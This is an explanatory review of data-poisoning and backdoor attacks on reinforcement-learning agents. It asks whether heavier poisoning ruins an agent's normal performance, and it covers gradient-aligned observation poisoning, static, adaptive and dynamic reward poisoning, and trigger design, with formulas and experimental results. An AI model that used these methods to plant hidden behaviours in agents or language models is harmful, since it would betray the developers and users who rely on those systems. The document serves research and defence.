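# Why over-modifying training data can ruin reinforcement-learning agents: instability and the trade-off between attack success and normal performance

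## How reinforcement learning works and how its data can be poisoned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs and robots and to fine-tune large language models. Data poisoning means tampering with the data a machine-learning system learns from. Some attackers just want the agent to fail, while others want it to work well nearly all the time and misbehave only in situations they have chosen. The second goal is harder to achieve because the agent has to learn both behaviours from the same training data.

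### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for picking an action in each state; π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Often the agent has no direct access to the state and works from an observation, such as a camera image or a game screen. An attacker can therefore alter the observation without changing the state itself.

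The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late adds 8.1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. Values obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = expected immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state

Take an invented warehouse robot with three states: Dock, Aisle and Finished. At the Dock it can hand its parcel to a human colleague, which earns 5 and ends the episode, or drive into the Aisle, which earns nothing yet. In the Aisle its only action is to shelve the parcel. That works 80% of the time, earns 10 and ends the episode. Otherwise the robot rolls back to the Dock with nothing. Finished has a value of 0, since no rewards follow it. For the policy that always drives, with γ = 0.9:

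V(Aisle) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(Dock) = 8 + 0.18 × V(Dock)

V(Dock) = 0 + 0.9 × V(Aisle)

Putting the second line into the first gives V(Aisle) ≈ 9.55 and V(Dock) ≈ 8.59. Driving beats the handover, which is worth 5.

Now suppose someone alters the records so that every successful shelving appears to earn 5. The value of driving from the Dock drops to about 4.3, so the handover becomes the better choice. The robot's behaviour at the Dock changes even though nobody altered any records from the Dock.

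### How an agent uses its data

Designers seldom know the probabilities in advance, so the agent has to learn from experience. It receives this experience as a sequence of records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

A value-based learner estimates what each action is worth and mostly takes the one with the highest estimate. The classic method is Q-learning, where Q(s,a) stands for the value of action a in state s. After each step the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

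Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is the step size. Suppose the estimate for driving from the Dock is 2, the estimate for shelving in the Aisle is 6, and α is 0.5. Driving earns 0, so the target is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and the new estimate is 3.7. The target depends on another estimate, the 6, rather than on an observed return. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. It passes information about a distant reward back quickly, but it passes errors back just as quickly, and under some conditions the estimates diverge. Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the neural-network version, draw their updates from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. A poisoned step in the buffer can affect many updates, some of them long after the agent has changed its behaviour.

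Policy-gradient learners adjust the policy directly. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a neural network outputs a probability for each action. The agent acts for a while under its current policy, and the algorithm compares what followed each action with the value estimate for that state. It then raises the probability of actions that did better than the estimate and lowers the rest. PPO also limits each update. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) explains that the algorithm takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and clips it to a band around 1. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, raising an action's probability from 0.25 to above 0.30 adds nothing further to the training objective in that round. PPO then discards the batch of data, and the agent gathers a new one.

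On-policy methods such as PPO train only on recent data from the current policy, while off-policy methods such as DQN also reuse old data. On-policy training is usually more stable, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), while off-policy methods learn more from each sample. Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Execute Order 66* that poison made for an old policy stops influencing a policy-gradient learner once the learner discards the old samples, so the attacker has to keep making new poison throughout training.

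With either method, the agent's own policy decides what it learns from next. Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), writes the probability of a whole trajectory τ, from first state to last, as a product over its steps:

p(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × p(rₜ|sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)

The policy affects which data the agent collects at every step. If the robot drives nine times out of ten, a thousand episodes yield about 1,100 records from the Aisle (some failed attempts lead to a second try). If tampering lowers the rate of driving to 2%, the next thousand episodes yield about 20. The robot's mistake therefore reduces the number of untampered records that could correct it. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because its training photographs stay the same whatever it has learned.

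### Kinds of poisoning

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning broadly as any adversarial attack during the training stage. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead manipulates the inputs of a model that is already trained.

An availability attack makes the agent bad at its task in general, while a targeted attack changes its behaviour only in chosen situations. NIST divides targeted attacks into "targeted" poisoning of a few selected samples and "backdoor" poisoning, in which a pattern called a trigger sets off the planted behaviour wherever it appears. Foley and colleagues tried both forms and illustrate them with a self-driving car. The first makes the car drive badly only on one particular road, and the second makes it drive badly whenever a particular billboard comes into view, on any road. Here, "targeted attack"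 covers both forms, because in both the attacker has the same difficulty keeping the rest of the agent's behaviour intact.

NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually detects availability attacks, since they reduce performance so much. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs the agent to keep performing well, because otherwise the victim may never deploy it.

### Who can alter what

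In most published attacks, the attacker has a good deal of power. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) observes that earlier backdoor research on reinforcement learning typically relied on read and write access to the victim's training process. Attacks vary a lot in what the attacker modifies, and results from one setting may not carry over to another.

Foley and colleagues' attacker alters only observations, by slightly changing the pixels in a fraction of the game screens. The attacker cannot control rewards or the policy but does read the agent's network parameters, which is a large privilege. Some attackers may control only part of the observation. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) argues that an attacker in the physical world can manipulate only some of a robot's sensor inputs, whereas most experiments use games in which the attacker controls the entire observation.

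Attackers can also poison rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees each state, action and reward, then passes a changed reward to the learner. The paper mentions recommender systems, where people can manipulate the feedback that serves as reward. Language models are similarly exposed because developers often train them on human ratings. *TrojanTO* (2025) lists this kind of training among the places where reward poisoning can occur.

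An attacker can also falsify the recorded actions. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), the attacker edits the stored states, actions and rewards after an episode ends, so the log contains actions the agent never took. In TrojDRL, an early attack by Kiourti and colleagues, the attacker can instead override the agent's action during the episode, and the environment responds to the forced action.

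Timing also affects how much the attacker knows. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) calls an attack "inner-loop" if the attacker must decide at each step, before seeing how the episode turns out, and "outer-loop" if the attacker edits whole episodes afterwards. It treats both as requiring the same level of access, because both assume an intruder on the training machine. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes, however, that outer-loop attacks often require malware with access to the machine's memory. Its attacker is instead the developer of a simulator, the software world in which many robots train. Common robotics simulators take in an action and return the next state, while the victim's own code computes the reward. A malicious developer can therefore change the state that follows an action but can't see or change the reward.

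In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed data set without interacting with an environment during training. Anyone who contributed records could have altered them beforehand. NIST warns that an adversary with limited funds could control a fraction of the public data sets that developers use for training.

Some attacks bypass the agent's training data. In the scenario in *PNAct* (2025), a user hires someone else to do the training or downloads a finished model, so the supplier controls everything. One of the two attacks in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) edits a trained agent's parameters without using any data. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), the attacker plants the behaviour in a language model before reinforcement learning starts and has no access to the rewards or data used in that stage.

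### Measuring success and damage

The attack success rate, one of two measures of how well a targeted attack has worked, is how often the agent takes the attacker's target action when the trigger is present. In symbols, it is the average over states s of π⁺(a⁺|δ(s)), where π⁺ is the poisoned agent's policy, a⁺ the target action and δ(s) the state with the trigger added. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues measure it by running an ordinary episode, adding the trigger to every observation, and recording the probability of the target action. An exact match is unrealistic for continuous actions, such as steering angles, so in their simulator study they use the distance between the agent's action and the target.

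Normal performance is the agent's return when no trigger is present, usually as a share of what an unpoisoned agent earns.

In a hypothetical example, a driving agent averages 400 points per episode after clean training, and an attacker's target action is "accelerate". Without the trigger, the poisoned agent averages 360 points, so its normal performance is 360/400 = 90%. When testers add the trigger to 1,000 observations, the poisoned agent accelerates in 850 of them, so the attack success rate is 85%.

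Both figures can mislead. If the clean agent already accelerates in 300 of those 1,000 situations, the attack has added 55 percentage points, not 85. In a game with four actions, a success rate of 25% may be no better than chance. The ratio for normal performance doesn't work when returns are negative, because an agent whose return falls from −20 to −30 would score 150%. *SleeperNets* avoids this in its formal definition, which uses the average absolute difference in value between the poisoned and clean agents, but its results table reports the ratio, capped at 100%. The cap hides any case where the poisoned agent did better.

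### How much poison

Two quantities describe how much an attacker modifies the training data. The poisoning rate, β, is the share of training steps that the attacker alters. The perturbation size is how far each altered observation or reward moves from its true value. With a million training steps and a rate of 0.5%, the attacker alters 5,000 steps, but each change could be tiny or enormous.

Attacks can make small changes to many samples or large changes to a few. In one game, Foley and colleagues poisoned 25% of the data but changed each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 1 in the milder version of the attack and 8 in the stronger. The *SleeperNets* experiments include poisoning rates as low as 0.0006%, but the changes to individual rewards could be large. In some tests on a motorway-merging task, the attacker replaced the reward at a poisoned step with plus or minus 40.

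Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues combine the number and size of the changes into one measure, the total cost of an attack, by adding up the absolute change in reward over every step. Changing 10,000 rewards by 0.1 each gives a total of 1,000, and so does changing 25 rewards by 40 each. The sum is convenient for proofs, but it treats these two attacks as equal, and a learning algorithm might respond to them very differently. When Foley and colleagues warn that "over-modifying training data could have catastrophic effects" on learning, the warning could therefore apply to too many changes, changes that are too large, or both.

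In their paper on inception attacks, Rathbun and colleagues describe the common expectation that a higher poisoning rate β makes the attack more likely to succeed but may make the agent worse at its real task. Suppose the attacker of the driving agent raises β, and the attack's success rate climbs from 85% to 99% while the agent's average score without the trigger drops from 360 to 220. Normal performance is now 55%, and a victim would very likely notice.

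Researchers differ on whether a more successful attack must reduce the agent's normal performance. Foley and colleagues suspect that it usually does, because reinforcement learning is unstable and heavy tampering can ruin what the agent learns overall. *SleeperNets* attributes the harm to badly chosen rewards and holds that an attacker who sets them well can succeed fully with almost no loss of normal performance. A third answer, drawn from the work on inception attacks and that of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, is that the loss depends on the task and on what the attacker may alter, so an attack can do little harm to one agent's normal performance and be infeasible against another agent.

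## The view that heavy poisoning ruins the agent

The argument that the trade-off is fragile starts from a contrast with image classification, where targeted poisoning barely affects the victim's normal performance. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) altered 0.05% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In 80% of trials, a classifier trained from scratch on the altered collection mislabelled the one photograph they had targeted. They note that such attacks are hard to detect because the classifier's general accuracy doesn't noticeably drop.

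Foley and colleagues described a "seemingly more fragile trade-off" in reinforcement learning between the attack's success and the agent's overall abilities. They attributed this to unstable training and expected that large changes to the data could ruin the whole policy, not just the behaviour at the target. Because PPO discards old data, the attacker also has to keep poisoning new data, which disturbs training throughout. They therefore aimed to alter few observations, alter each one very slightly, and choose the alterations that would have the most effect.

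They also suggest that this trade-off is "perhaps" why so many earlier attacks only tried to make the agent fail. The targeted attacks that had worked, such as TrojDRL, altered states, actions and rewards. The argument is plausible, but it is a reason for designing an attack in a certain way, not a finding. They cite a textbook chapter on the difficulties of reinforcement learning for the instability of training, and they write that over-modification "could" be catastrophic, so any support has to come from experiments.

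### Gradient alignment

A neural network learns by gradient descent. At each step the training algorithm takes a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, and computes its gradient, which shows how the loss changes as each of the network's parameters changes. It then moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker has a loss too. For a target action a⁺ at a target state s⁺, the one Foley and colleagues use comes to

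L_attack = −log π(a⁺|s⁺)

The negative log-probability of the target action is about 1.20 when the agent picks that action 30% of the time, and about 0.42 when it picks it 66% of the time. The attacker wants training to lower this number, but the victim's algorithm only lowers the victim's own loss.

Geiping and colleagues got round this problem in image classification with gradient alignment. The attacker looks for small changes to the training data that make the victim's training gradient point the same way as the attacker's gradient. When the victim then takes an ordinary training step, the attacker's loss falls as well. The measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

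cos = (g_train · g_attack) / (|g_train| × |g_attack|)

The cosine similarity (cos) of two gradients is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The attacker minimises 1 − cos while changing each pixel's colour values by at most ε. A value of 120 can become 119 or 121 when ε is 1, and anything from 112 to 128 when ε is 8.

In a hypothetical network with two parameters, suppose the attacker's gradient is (3, 4) and the gradient from clean data is (4, −3). Their dot product is 0, so clean training neither helps nor hinders the attack. With a step size of 0.01, one step lowers the loss on the real task by about 0.01 × 25 = 0.25.

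Suppose small changes to the data turn the training gradient to (5, 0). Its cosine with the attacker's gradient rises to 15/25 = 0.6. A step lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.15, but it lowers the real task's loss by only 0.20. Suppose larger changes turn the gradient to (4, 3), which raises the cosine to 0.96. Each step then lowers the attacker's loss by 0.24 and the real task's by 0.07. The agent learns its task more slowly because both objectives use the same parameters, even though training is stable in this example. If the attacker's gradient had pointed roughly the same way as the clean one from the start, the attack would barely have slowed the agent's learning of its real task.

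Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss keeps falling as long as the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough. They call this alignment their strongest assumption because they compute the poison for a single set of parameters, while the victim's network passes through many. In their tests, the gradients stayed aligned throughout training. A reinforcement-learning agent is a harder target because its data change along with its parameters, so Foley and colleagues recompute the poison during training.

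Others have since used the technique on fixed data, where the attacker doesn't have to adapt to a changing policy. *Winter Soldier* (2025) applies it to the text used to pre-train language models. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) altered 10% of the data used to fine-tune a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. But they aimed to lower the agent's return, not to plant a chosen behaviour.

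### Seaquest and Breakout

Foley and colleagues trained PPO agents on two Atari games. The harder one, Seaquest, has 18 possible actions. The researchers picked a target state that the agent would not meet in training. In that state, unpoisoned agents chose "up-right-fire" 72% of the time, "up-right" 6% of the time, and "left" or "down" almost never. These agents earned about 1,696 points per episode. The attack altered 25% of the observations. Each row below shows the average results of ten agents poisoned under the same cap.

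| Target action | Chosen at target state, cap of 1 | Reward, cap of 1 | Chosen at target state, cap of 8 | Reward, cap of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% | 1,126 | 93% | 948 |
| Down | 30% | 951 | 66% | 858 |
| Down-left | 79% | 927 | 85% | 842 |
| Up-right | 76% | 1,979 | 88% | 2,139 |

For "down", raising the cap from 1 to 8 more than doubled the attack's success and lowered the reward from 951 to 858. Success also rose and reward also fell for "left" and "down-left". These results fit the view that the agents are fragile, but most of the damage had already happened at a cap of 1. Going from no poison to that cap lowered the "down" agents' reward by about 745 points, and raising the cap to 8 lowered it by only another 94. An agent close to collapse should have reacted more strongly to the larger changes.

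The "up-right" results are stronger evidence against this view. The attacker altered the same share of the data under the same caps, yet the agents scored 17% and 26% above the unpoisoned average. Foley and colleagues suggest that swapping "up-right-fire" for "up-right" may make little difference to the game. If so, the harm in Seaquest depended heavily on which action the attacker wanted, and the amount of altered data alone can't explain it.

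Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, was easier to attack. It has four actions, and trained agents chose among them fairly evenly at the target state, so the choice seemed to matter little. With a cap of 1, Foley and colleagues could make the agents take any of the four actions there without lowering their overall performance.

They then tried a watermark over a quarter of the screen as a trigger. In Breakout they altered 5% of the observations with a cap of 8 and trained four agents for each target action. Tested on 1,024 states with the watermark present, the agents took the target action between 97% and 99.5% of the time. Their average rewards without it ranged from 192 to 236, and Foley and colleagues describe the drops as minor. The watermark also worked in Seaquest, but normal performance dropped more, and the drop was larger the further the target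 action was from "up-right-fire". All the agents could still play reasonably well.

One test failed completely. Foley and colleagues altered all of the training data in Breakout, with a cap of 8, but computed the changes from another agent's gradients. In each of four attempts, the victim put 100% of its probability on an action other than the target. Foley and colleagues think the two agents may have been at different stages of training, or may have started from different random parameters. Either explanation fits the claim that poison has to match the current policy, and the result shows that altering more data does not make up for altering it in the wrong direction. This was the heaviest poisoning in the paper, so game scores would have been the most direct evidence on whether over-modification ruins an agent, but the table for this test lists only action probabilities.

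The other experiments also have gaps. Two games and four to ten agents per row are a small sample, especially since the paper gives averages with no measure of spread. It also doesn't give the number of agents behind the unpoisoned score of 1,696, so some of the apparent gain for "up-right" could be due to chance. The Seaquest test kept the poisoning rate at 25%, so it shows only the effect of perturbation size. The attacker could also read the victim's parameters at every stage. An attacker without that access might have to make larger changes, or might fail as in the Breakout test.

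The most useful missing experiment is a control that makes *random* changes of the same size to a quarter of the observations. Without it, nobody can tell whether the Seaquest agents lost points because so much of their data had changed or because the changes pushed them towards a bad action. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar comparison for attacks meant to lower an agent's return on a simulated walking task. Random noise cut the return from 3,718 to 3,152, while changes aligned with the attacker's gradient cut it to 2,129 under the same budget. In another setting the difference was only 91 points. Agents that learn from fixed data can apparently tolerate a fair amount of random change, and the direction of the changes often matters a good deal.

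### Larger rewards for the target action

Foley and colleagues did not change the rewards, but most backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning do. The attacker replaces or raises the reward at the poisoned steps so that the agent learns to associate the trigger with the target action. Making this "backdoor reward" too large is another way to over-modify the data, and there is broader evidence here for a trade-off between attack success and normal performance.

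In a pilot study for *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) defined 38 backdoors across six standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a spacecraft. Each backdoor paired one or more triggers with target actions. They trained agents with backdoor rewards of different fixed sizes and found that larger rewards tended to raise the attack's success and lower the agent's normal performance. No single size worked for every task, since a value that planted the behaviour in one agent had no effect on another, and some settings failed outright.

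On this view, the agent in effect learns two tasks with one network. The planted task is much simpler because the agent only has to link a trigger to an action, so it can dominate early training, before the agent has learned much about the real task. A large reward for that action makes this more likely, but a small one may leave the trigger with no effect.

The main experiments covered 11 tasks, 53 backdoors and three learning algorithms, with three random seeds for each result. Ma and colleagues compared several rules for setting the backdoor reward, including two fixed ones from earlier attacks. One replaces the reward with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 otherwise. The other adds 10 to the reward only when the agent takes the target action. The table gives normal performance, then attack success, for agents with a single backdoor. Both run from 0 to 1, and normal performance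 is the agent's score rescaled between a lower and an upper bound for the task.

| Task | Reward of ±1 | Bonus of 10 | Adaptive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.991 / 0.980 | 0.965 / 0.996 | 0.999 / 0.981 |
| Pendulum | 1.000 / 0.647 | 1.000 / 0.824 | 1.000 / 0.821 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.972 / 0.883 | 0.508 / 0.998 | 0.880 / 0.891 |
| Hopper | 0.442 / 0.995 | 0.218 / 0.994 | 0.819 / 0.846 |
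| Average of all 13 task-and-algorithm pairs | 0.908 / 0.576 | 0.754 / 0.736 | 0.939 / 0.850 |

On average, switching from the ±1 rule to the bonus of 10 raised attack success by 16 percentage points and lowered normal performance by 15 points, but the results varied a lot. Normal performance was lower with the bonus in eight of the 13 pairs, the same in four and slightly higher in one. In Pendulum, the bonus raised attack success without visibly reducing normal performance. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the ±1 rule had already cut the agent's normal performance by more than half, and the bonus halved what was left without making the attack more successful.

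The two rules also differ in more than reward size, since one overwrites the real reward and punishes every other action while the other does neither. The pilot study is the cleaner evidence that size matters, because the researchers varied reward size under a single rule.

The last column shows Ma and colleagues' own attack, which changes the backdoor reward as training goes on. In principle it works like a thermostat with two readings. The attacker keeps track of both the agent's normal performance and the attack's success, raises the reward if the attack is lagging and lowers it if the agent is getting worse at its real task, until the reward settles at a value that serves both. The attacker makes these adjustments sparingly, because Ma and colleagues expect frequent changes to destabilise training, perhaps beyond recovery. (Something like this happened in their trials of defences, where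 a retraining method that kept changing the learning rate did lasting damage to normal performance.)

This attack beat both fixed rules on both averages, so a higher success rate doesn't have to mean a worse agent if the alternative is a poorly chosen reward. But the trade-off remained on the three robotics tasks. When Ma and colleagues removed the adaptive search, their agents kept 0.986 of normal performance, but the attack's success rate was only 0.011. With the search, the success rate was 0.888 and normal performance was 0.897, about nine percentage points lower than without it.

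*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later found much the same pattern when it retested the adaptive attack alongside the attack from which Ma and colleagues had taken the bonus of 10. Across the nine tasks run with PPO, the bonus attack averaged 0.92 for attack success and left the agent with an average normal performance of 0.68. The adaptive attack averaged 0.84 for success, with normal performance at 0.91. The two teams share an author, so this is not a fully independent check.

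### Early poison and erratic training

The timing of the poisoning may matter as well as its size. Li and colleagues poisoned Hopper agents from the start of training. The attack's success rose quickly, but normal performance stayed near zero until the end. Of these experiments, this one came closest to the catastrophe that Foley and colleagues warned about. An untrained agent has no working policy to fall back on, and if it learns the planted behaviour first, it may never collect the experience it needs for the real task.

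Li and colleagues' own attack waits until the agent's performance has levelled out. With PPO, their Hopper agents reached 0.941 of normal performance with a success rate of 0.983. These results can't be credited to the delay alone, because the attack also uses a more carefully chosen trigger. In *UNIDOOR*, where the attacker also waits before poisoning, removing the delay did no harm on the three robotics tasks, including Hopper. Normal performance was 0.944 without the delay and 0.897 with it. The adaptive reward may already have been protecting those agents. Early poisoning can ruin an agent, but it doesn't always do so.

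*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as *UNIDOOR*, gives the most direct evidence that poisoning disturbs the training process itself. It compares the networks of agents trained normally on nine tasks with those of agents trained under four backdoor attacks. One measure was sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the network's parameters shift a little. The range of sharpness was 635% wider under attack than in ordinary training, and the range of the size of the network's weights was 99% wider. Ma, Lin and colleagues attribute this to the combination of rare triggers and large backdoor rewards, because the agent has to learn the planted behaviour from a handful of examples, each of which strongly affects a small part of the network.

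A range depends on its most extreme values, so a few bad runs could account for much of the 635%. Training can also be erratic without making the final agent any worse. A stronger test is to make training steadier and see whether the trade-off shrinks. Ma and colleagues tried seven techniques for keeping agents able to learn, including sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers the network towards parameters where small shifts hardly change the loss. When the attacker poisoned robotics agents that were already trained, this technique raised the attack's success from 0.178 to 0.326 and normal performance from 0.745 to 0.814, as one would expect if unstable training contributed to the trade-off. Most of the other techniques reduced both. Clipping the network's weights, for example, lowered attack success by an average of 17% and normal performance by 20%, although it is also meant to keep learning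 stable.

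## The view that the harm comes from badly chosen rewards

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues explain the damage without assuming that training is unstable. An agent learns whatever behavior earns the most reward in its training data. Tampered data define a slightly different task, the poisoned problem, and a good learner will solve that task instead of the real one. Even flawless training will therefore produce a bad agent if the best policy for the poisoned problem performs badly on the real task. The attacker sacrifices no normal performance when the same policy is best for both.

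### Two tasks that defeat fixed rewards

TrojDRL and several later attacks used static reward poisoning. At every poisoned step, the attacker replaces the reward with a fixed number, whatever the state:

r = +c if the agent takes the target action, and −c if it doesn't

Rathbun and colleagues built two small tasks to show how this can go wrong. In one of them, the agent never learns the target action. It begins in a state called Start, and if it takes the target action there, it earns nothing more after that step. The other action leads to a state called Survive, where the agent collects c at every step for ever. If the trigger is present at Start, the target action brings in c, while the other action costs c and then opens the stream of payments:

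Target action: c

Other action: −c + (c + γc + γ²c + …) = c/(1 − γ) − c

With γ = 0.9, the other action is worth 10c − c = 9c, against c for the target action. It wins whenever γ is above 0.5, and designers usually set γ much higher than that. (The sum counts the first payment in full, although it arrives one step after the choice. Discounting it gives 8c and moves the threshold to γ = 2/3, but the conclusion is the same.)

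A larger c doesn't help, because Survive pays c too. This makes the result weaker than it may sound. The proof shows that for every bonus there is a task that defeats it, which is different from showing that one task defeats every bonus. Suppose instead that Survive naturally pays 1 per step, and that the attacker poisons a share β of the later steps, each of which then pays c. The target action wins if

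2c > [γ/(1 − γ)] × (1 − β + βc)

With γ = 0.99 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, any bonus above about 65 is enough. Raising the rate to 5% makes the attack impossible in this version of the task, however large the bonus. At that rate, raising c by 1 adds 2 to the left-hand side and 4.95 to the right, because the agent does better to give up one bonus now and collect many later.

In the other task, the agent learns the target action perfectly but gets worse at its real job. It can reach a finish, which pays c, by a short route with one state on the way or a long route with two. Without poison the short route is better, since the prize arrives sooner. Now suppose the trigger appears with probability β at each state along the way, and the agent takes the target action there and collects c:

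Short route: γβc + γ²c

Long route: γβc + γ²βc + γ³c

The long route offers one more chance of a bonus but delays the prize by a step. It has the higher value when γ is above 1 − β. The table gives the value of each route for γ = 0.99 and c = 1.

| Poisoning rate | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.970 | Short |
| 0.5% | 0.985 | 0.980 | Short |
| 5% | 1.030 | 1.069 | Long |

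Poisoning has no effect on the agent's choice of route until the rate exceeds 1%. Beyond that, an agent that learns perfectly takes the wrong route, because the extra poison has changed which route is best in training.

The long route reduces the real return by only 1%, so this agent would still seem to perform normally. But the same comparison applies to every further delay, so if the agent could also walk in circles before finishing, then at a rate of 5% it would always gain by circling once more and would never finish. Its normal performance would drop to zero as the rate passed 1%. This might look like the collapse that Foley and colleagues feared, even though training had been stable.

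The task also bears on whether "over-modifying" means too many changes or changes that are too large. If the finish pays P and the attacker leaves that step alone, delay becomes worthwhile when

βc > (1 − γ)P

The choice of route depends only on the product of the poisoning rate and the bonus, so poisoning ten times as many steps has the same effect as making each bonus ten times larger.

These examples help explain why Ma and colleagues found no fixed reward that worked for all 38 backdoors. The bonus has to outweigh whatever the agent would lose by taking the target action, and that amount varies between tasks and between states of the same task. Their adaptive attack finds a suitable bonus for each task, but that bonus may still be too large in some states and too small in others. This could be one reason the trade-off persisted in their robotics tasks.

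### Rewards that cancel their own side effects

At the Dock, the warehouse robot can hand over its parcel for a reward of 5 or drive into the Aisle, which is worth 8.59 in total. The attacker wants it to hand over the parcel whenever a trigger is present. Under static poisoning, handing over at a triggered Dock is worth c and driving is worth 8.59 − c, so c must be above about 4.3 for handing over to be worth more.

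With c = 5 the robot learns the target action, but a triggered Dock now has a value of 5, while a normal one has a value of 8.59. A failed attempt in the Aisle sends the robot back to the Dock, where the trigger is sometimes present. Failure therefore seems worse than it is, which lowers the estimated value of the Aisle and, in turn, of driving from a normal Dock. A small error is harmless, but with enough poison it could reverse a decision, as in the task with two routes.

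Rathbun and colleagues propose dynamic reward poisoning, in which the changes depend on what the agent expects to earn later. Write V′ for values in the poisoned problem. At a triggered state, the reward becomes

r = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ × V′(next state)

The subtraction cancels everything the agent could earn afterwards, so only the 1 or the 0 counts. At a triggered Dock, handing over ends the episode and is worth 1. Driving brings a reward of −8.59, which offsets the 8.59 the robot can expect from the Aisle, so driving is worth 0.

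The step that leads from a normal state into a triggered one also needs a correction:

r = real reward − γ × V′(triggered state) + γ × V′(same state without the trigger)

When the robot rolls back from the Aisle to a triggered Dock, its real reward is 0, and the corrected reward is 0 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 8.59 = 6.83. The triggered Dock adds a discounted value of 0.9. The total is 7.73, the same as for rolling back to a normal Dock, so the trigger no longer affects the value of the Aisle.

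### Why the two best policies coincide

Rathbun and colleagues prove two lemmas about these corrected rewards that hold for every policy π. Here V(s) is the value of a normal state s in the real task, and δ(s) is s with the trigger added.

Lemma 1: V′(δ(s)) = π(a⁺|δ(s))

Lemma 2: V′(s) = V(s)

Under the first lemma, the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the agent takes the target action there. The reward subtracts the discounted value of the next state and the Bellman equation adds it back, so the target action has a value of 1 and every other action has a value of 0. If the robot hands over its parcel at a triggered Dock 30% of the time, that Dock has a value of 0.3.

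Under the second, poisoning has no effect on the value of any normal state. If the next state carries no trigger, the reward and the future are both real. If it does, the correction replaces the triggered state's value with that of its normal version. V′ therefore obeys the same Bellman equation as V, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. Suppose the largest gap between V′ and V at any state were 10. Each gap equals γ times an average of the gaps at the possible next states, so with γ = 0.99 no gap could exceed 9.9. This contradicts the gap of 10, and the same reasoning rules out every gap except zero. The lemma also holds for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the proof works backwards from the last step.

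Two theorems follow:

- **Theorem 1.** A policy is optimal in the triggered states of the poisoned problem if and only if it always takes the target action there. The value of a triggered state is a probability, so it can't be higher than 1, and it reaches 1 only if the agent never does anything else.
- **Theorem 2.** A policy is optimal in the normal states of the poisoned problem if and only if it is optimal in the real task. Every policy has the same value in both problems, so both rank the policies in the same order.

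The result no longer depends on the poisoning rate. With corrected rewards, the short route in the earlier example is worth 0.980 and the long one 0.970, whether the attacker poisons 0.5% of the steps or 50%. This implies that no amount of poison changes the best behaviour in normal states if the attacker compensates for it exactly, which is a much stronger claim than that careful attacks do less damage.

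Lemma 2 shows that even a suboptimal agent has the same value in normal states of the poisoned problem as in the real task, so a good result in training can't hide a loss of normal performance. But the lemma doesn't show that an agent will learn as well from poisoned data as it would have from clean data.

The theorems identify the best policies but don't prove that PPO, or any other algorithm, will find one. Rathbun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the victim's algorithm "must produce" a policy that serves both of the attacker's aims, because the algorithm is designed to maximise return.

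### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs assume that triggers never occur in the real task. Otherwise the same observation could receive two different rewards, and the agent would sometimes take the target action in ordinary use. In a Bitcoin-trading task, Rathbun and colleagues added a separate on/off signal to the observation instead of altering a price, because an altered price might have made the target action a sensible trade. A billboard used as a trigger would violate the assumption if a self-driving car also passed it on ordinary journeys. Rathbun and colleagues expect attacks to work anyway if such encounters are rare enough in training. The proofs also require each triggered observation to correspond to exactly one normal state, although the attacker never has to work out which one.

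The corrections also require the exact value of each state under the agent's current policy, which nobody has. The practical version of the attack waits until an episode ends and uses the return the agent received as an estimate. These estimates are right on average but noisy. For the robot at the Dock, the true value is 8.59, but an episode gives 9 if the first shelving attempt works and 7.29 if only the second one does. In a task with long episodes and a lot of randomness, single returns could be much further from the average.

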